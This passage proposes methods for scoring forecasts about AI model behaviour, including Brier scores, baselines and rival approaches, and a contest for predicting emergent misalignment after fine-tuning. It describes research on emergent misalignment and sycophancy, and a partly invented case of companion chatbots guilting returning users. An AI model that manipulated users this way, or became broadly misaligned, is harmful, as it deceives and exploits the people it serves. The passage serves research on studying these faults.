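A claim that something "could" happen has no probability to put into the formula. Mandel and Barnes tried counting such claims as 50%, but then a claim gets the same score whether or not it comes true. Scoring all of an author's "could" claims together at several probabilities is more informative. In this invented example, two of an author's ten "could" claims came true.

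| If "could" meant | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.52 |
| Baseline forecast of 10% | 0.17 |

The author beats the baseline only if "could" meant a probability between 10% and 30%, and even then only slightly. The word has to mean the same probability in every claim, because a friendly grader who read it as 80% for the two claims that came true and 5% for the other eight would give the author a near-perfect score of 0.01.

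When a prediction uses a word like "probably", the scorers can do as Lehner and colleagues did: ask several readers what probability they think the author had in mind, then average the answers. Readers' estimates differ. In that study, three people read all 14 documents, and one gave events an average probability of 71% while another gave 62%.

*Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* raises a more serious objection to this method. It comments on a later study in which the probabilities that readers attributed to the reports correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts, so they may partly have been reading their own opinions into the text. Lehner and colleagues had suggested including some readers who know nothing about the subject. That should help here, because such readers have fewer opinions about chatbots.

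### Rules for awkward cases

Scorers can handle partial credit most easily by splitting each claim into parts. If an author named the phenomenon but got the cause wrong, they should score the phenomenon and the cause separately. They have to agree on the parts before grading, because marking sentence by sentence is more lenient than requiring a whole prediction to be right.

Some outcomes will still be ambiguous, as about 20% were for Mandel and Barnes. They left these out of their main result. When they included them, counted as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the average score worsened only from 0.074 to 0.090. This works as a check but would be a strange main rule, because a 70% forecast would score 0.0025 for an outcome counted as 0.75, far better than the 0.09 it would get if the event happened in full.

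Scorers can leave a warning out of the main score if there is good evidence that a developer heeded it. They should also publish the score with the warning included, so that readers can see how much the result depends on leaving it out.

Scorers should not grade a claim until it is due, even if it has already come true. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions in January 2018 with dates running to 2050, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (2019) he began to grade them once a year. Few forum posts give dates, so the scorers should give every undated claim the same deadline, perhaps two years, before they look at any outcomes.

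An author who repeats a claim gets one score for it. Mandel and Barnes counted only the first appearance. Different claims that come from one idea are harder to score. If someone derives 12 predictions from the belief that models imitate fictional characters, the 12 will tend to succeed or fail together, so 12 successes are much weaker evidence than 12 unrelated ones. Scorers can average the claims within each idea, then average the ideas. When judging a forum as a whole, they should also average within each author first, or one prolific writer could decide the result.

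### Baselines and rival approaches

A baseline forecast may use only what people knew at the cut-off date. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in two of 12 open models, both large. That suggests a simple forecast of about 17% for the next open model, or more for a very large one. But it would be unfair to use that figure against a claim made in 2024, because nobody had it then.

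Beating a baseline shows that an author knew something, but not that the knowledge came from the author's theory. So the scorers also need a rival approach that a sensible person would have used without the theory. For model psychology, this could be a general argument about what training rewards, or a list of earlier chatbot faults. Where possible, people who favour the rival approach should make its forecasts, because a follower of simulator theory will probably apply it half-heartedly.

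### One claim from start to finish

A hypothetical forum post from November 2023 reads: "Companion chatbots will probably start telling users 'I was lonely without you,' because devoted characters in fiction talk that way."

The scorers' rule covers every post tagged by the end of 2023, so it includes this one. The extractors record the scope as any company's companion chatbot and the confidence as "probably". The claim has no deadline, so it gets the standard two years. They decide that for the claim to count as correct, a chatbot must say this unprompted to several users who have been away. They record the remark about fiction as a separate claim about the cause.

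Three readers take "probably" to mean 60%, 70% and 80%, an average of 70%. The scorers check earlier incident records and find that about 10% of comparable behaviours had appeared within two years, which they use as the baseline. For the rival approach, they describe the behaviour to three people who think mainly about business incentives. These people reason that companies want customers to come back, and their estimates average 50%.

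In one real failure on the mixed list, a companion app told returning users that it had cried while they were gone. In an invented one, an app accused returning users of seeing other chatbots. All three graders match the claim to the real failure. One also matches it to the invented failure, a slight sign that this grader reads too loosely. The author scores 0.09, the rival 0.25 and the baseline 0.81.

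Then the scorers check the cause. According to the incident report, the company had instructed the chatbot to greet people this way because it brought them back more often. The author gets more credit than the rival for predicting the behaviour. But the rival was right about the cause, and the episode does not support the theory about characters in fiction. An article that quoted the post beside the news story would have made the episode look like evidence for that theory.

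One claim can't establish much about an author, whether it proves right or wrong. Its result goes into a table with all the others, including the claims that failed.

### Predicting results that nobody has published

Even careful scorers will know too much about old incidents, so a cleaner test would ask for predictions of results that nobody outside the experiment has seen. Emergent misalignment suits this well. Researchers have found patterns inside models that help explain it, but only after the result was public. It would be more impressive to predict whether a new set of training examples will have the same effect.

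Research groups could give their training examples to a neutral organiser before training on them, and keep the results private until all forecasts have been submitted. If they could see the results first, they would mostly offer examples that had produced surprising behaviour. Entrants would see the examples, the model and the test questions, then estimate the probability that the model becomes broadly misaligned.

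The organiser would have to define "broadly misaligned" carefully. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that measured rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds, and that the usual tests can mistake lost ability for misalignment. They track eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, because models with similar overall rates can behave very differently. Under a workable rule from Chen and colleagues, a fault has emerged only if the increase is statistically significant and exceeds the drift that harmless training causes in the same model.

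People who use the persona view would first name the character they think the examples imply, then give their probability. If ten of them independently name the same character, the prediction comes from the theory. If they name five different characters and one turns out to be right, any credit belongs to whoever chose it. The organiser could also teach the theory to a random half of a group of newcomers. If that half forecast better, the theory would be the likely reason, since chance decided who learned it.

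The rivals would include methods that examine a model's internal activity before training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes an attempt to predict alignment scores from the model's earlier internal activity. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average the internal activity that new examples produce in a model not yet trained on them. They then add this average to the model's activity while it answers questions and see how its answers change. They tried this on examples that seem innocent but give a model trained on them a new preference. For one model, Qwen3-14B, they measured how often it named each thing as its favourite.

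| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The method got the direction right for Reagan but not the size, and it was badly wrong about New York. Its average error was about 41 percentage points, compared with 46 for assuming no change. Wang and colleagues tried adding the average at several strengths and reported the best result as the prediction. Entrants in a contest would have to choose the strength beforehand and might do worse.

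The contest also needs harmless examples. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model on insecure code, its rate of unsafe answers rose from about 41% to 45%, but training on secure code raised it to 48%. Someone who reasoned from the characters of good and bad programmers would presumably have expected the opposite, and a contest that used only harmful examples would not reveal this.

Simple baselines would be hard to beat. In Chen and colleagues' test, always predicting that a fault wouldn't emerge would have been right about 78% of the time. Ranking cases only by how often each fault emerges was correct 71% of the time, better than any AI model they simply asked for a forecast. But this method doesn't help a developer who wants to know which of two sets of examples is likelier to make a model sycophantic. On comparisons within a single fault, it did no better than guessing, while their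 own forecaster, which reads the examples, scored about 80%. The contest should use comparisons within a single fault, because they give no credit for knowing that some faults are common.

Luck would matter a lot in a small contest. If faults emerged as often as in Chen and colleagues' test, 20 sets of examples would produce a given fault only four or five times. The organiser would need several rounds before anyone could say much about which approach is best.

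### Objections to scoring research by its predictions

Counting successes rewards trivial predictions, and so does a raw Brier score. An author who gives a 99% chance that the next chatbot will sometimes state falsehoods will get an almost perfect score. Comparing that score with a good baseline's solves the problem, because a reasonable baseline would also be 99% and the author would gain nothing. A careless baseline, such as a coin toss, would still reward the trivial prediction.

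The worry that scoring discourages exploratory work is better founded. Evans's group found emergent misalignment by following up an odd answer, which no forecasting score would have rewarded. If funders relied heavily on such scores, researchers would have a reason to stay with behaviour they already understood, and they might stop publishing hunches. Some political forecasters told Lehner and colleagues that demands for clarity limit what they can say, and that numbers suggest false precision. An early idea about how models behave is often only a hunch, and a vague sentence may be the honest way to express it.

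It is probably best to let authors label a post as speculation when they publish it, and to leave such posts out of the score. Nobody could then cite those posts later as predictions. Authors who worry about looking alarmist can also state a low probability. A warning with a stated chance of 2% receives a penalty of only 0.0004 if nothing happens.

The third objection, that a score misses the value of explanation, is largely right. However well Chen and colleagues' formula forecasts emergent misalignment, it doesn't explain how the misalignment arises. A theory that forecasts no better than the formula might still lead researchers to a remedy that nobody would otherwise have tried.

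Part of this value can be scored, because a correct explanation should predict what happens when the conditions change. Anyone who believed in February 2025 that insecure code implies a malicious author could have predicted that the effect would shrink if the user had asked for the code as a teaching exercise. A contest could include pairs of experiments like that, which differ only in the detail that matters under the theory. The theory might do well on pairs where the formula does badly. But some useful explanations only organise what researchers already know or suggest where to look next, and a theorist who is good at that may deserve funding despite a mediocre score.
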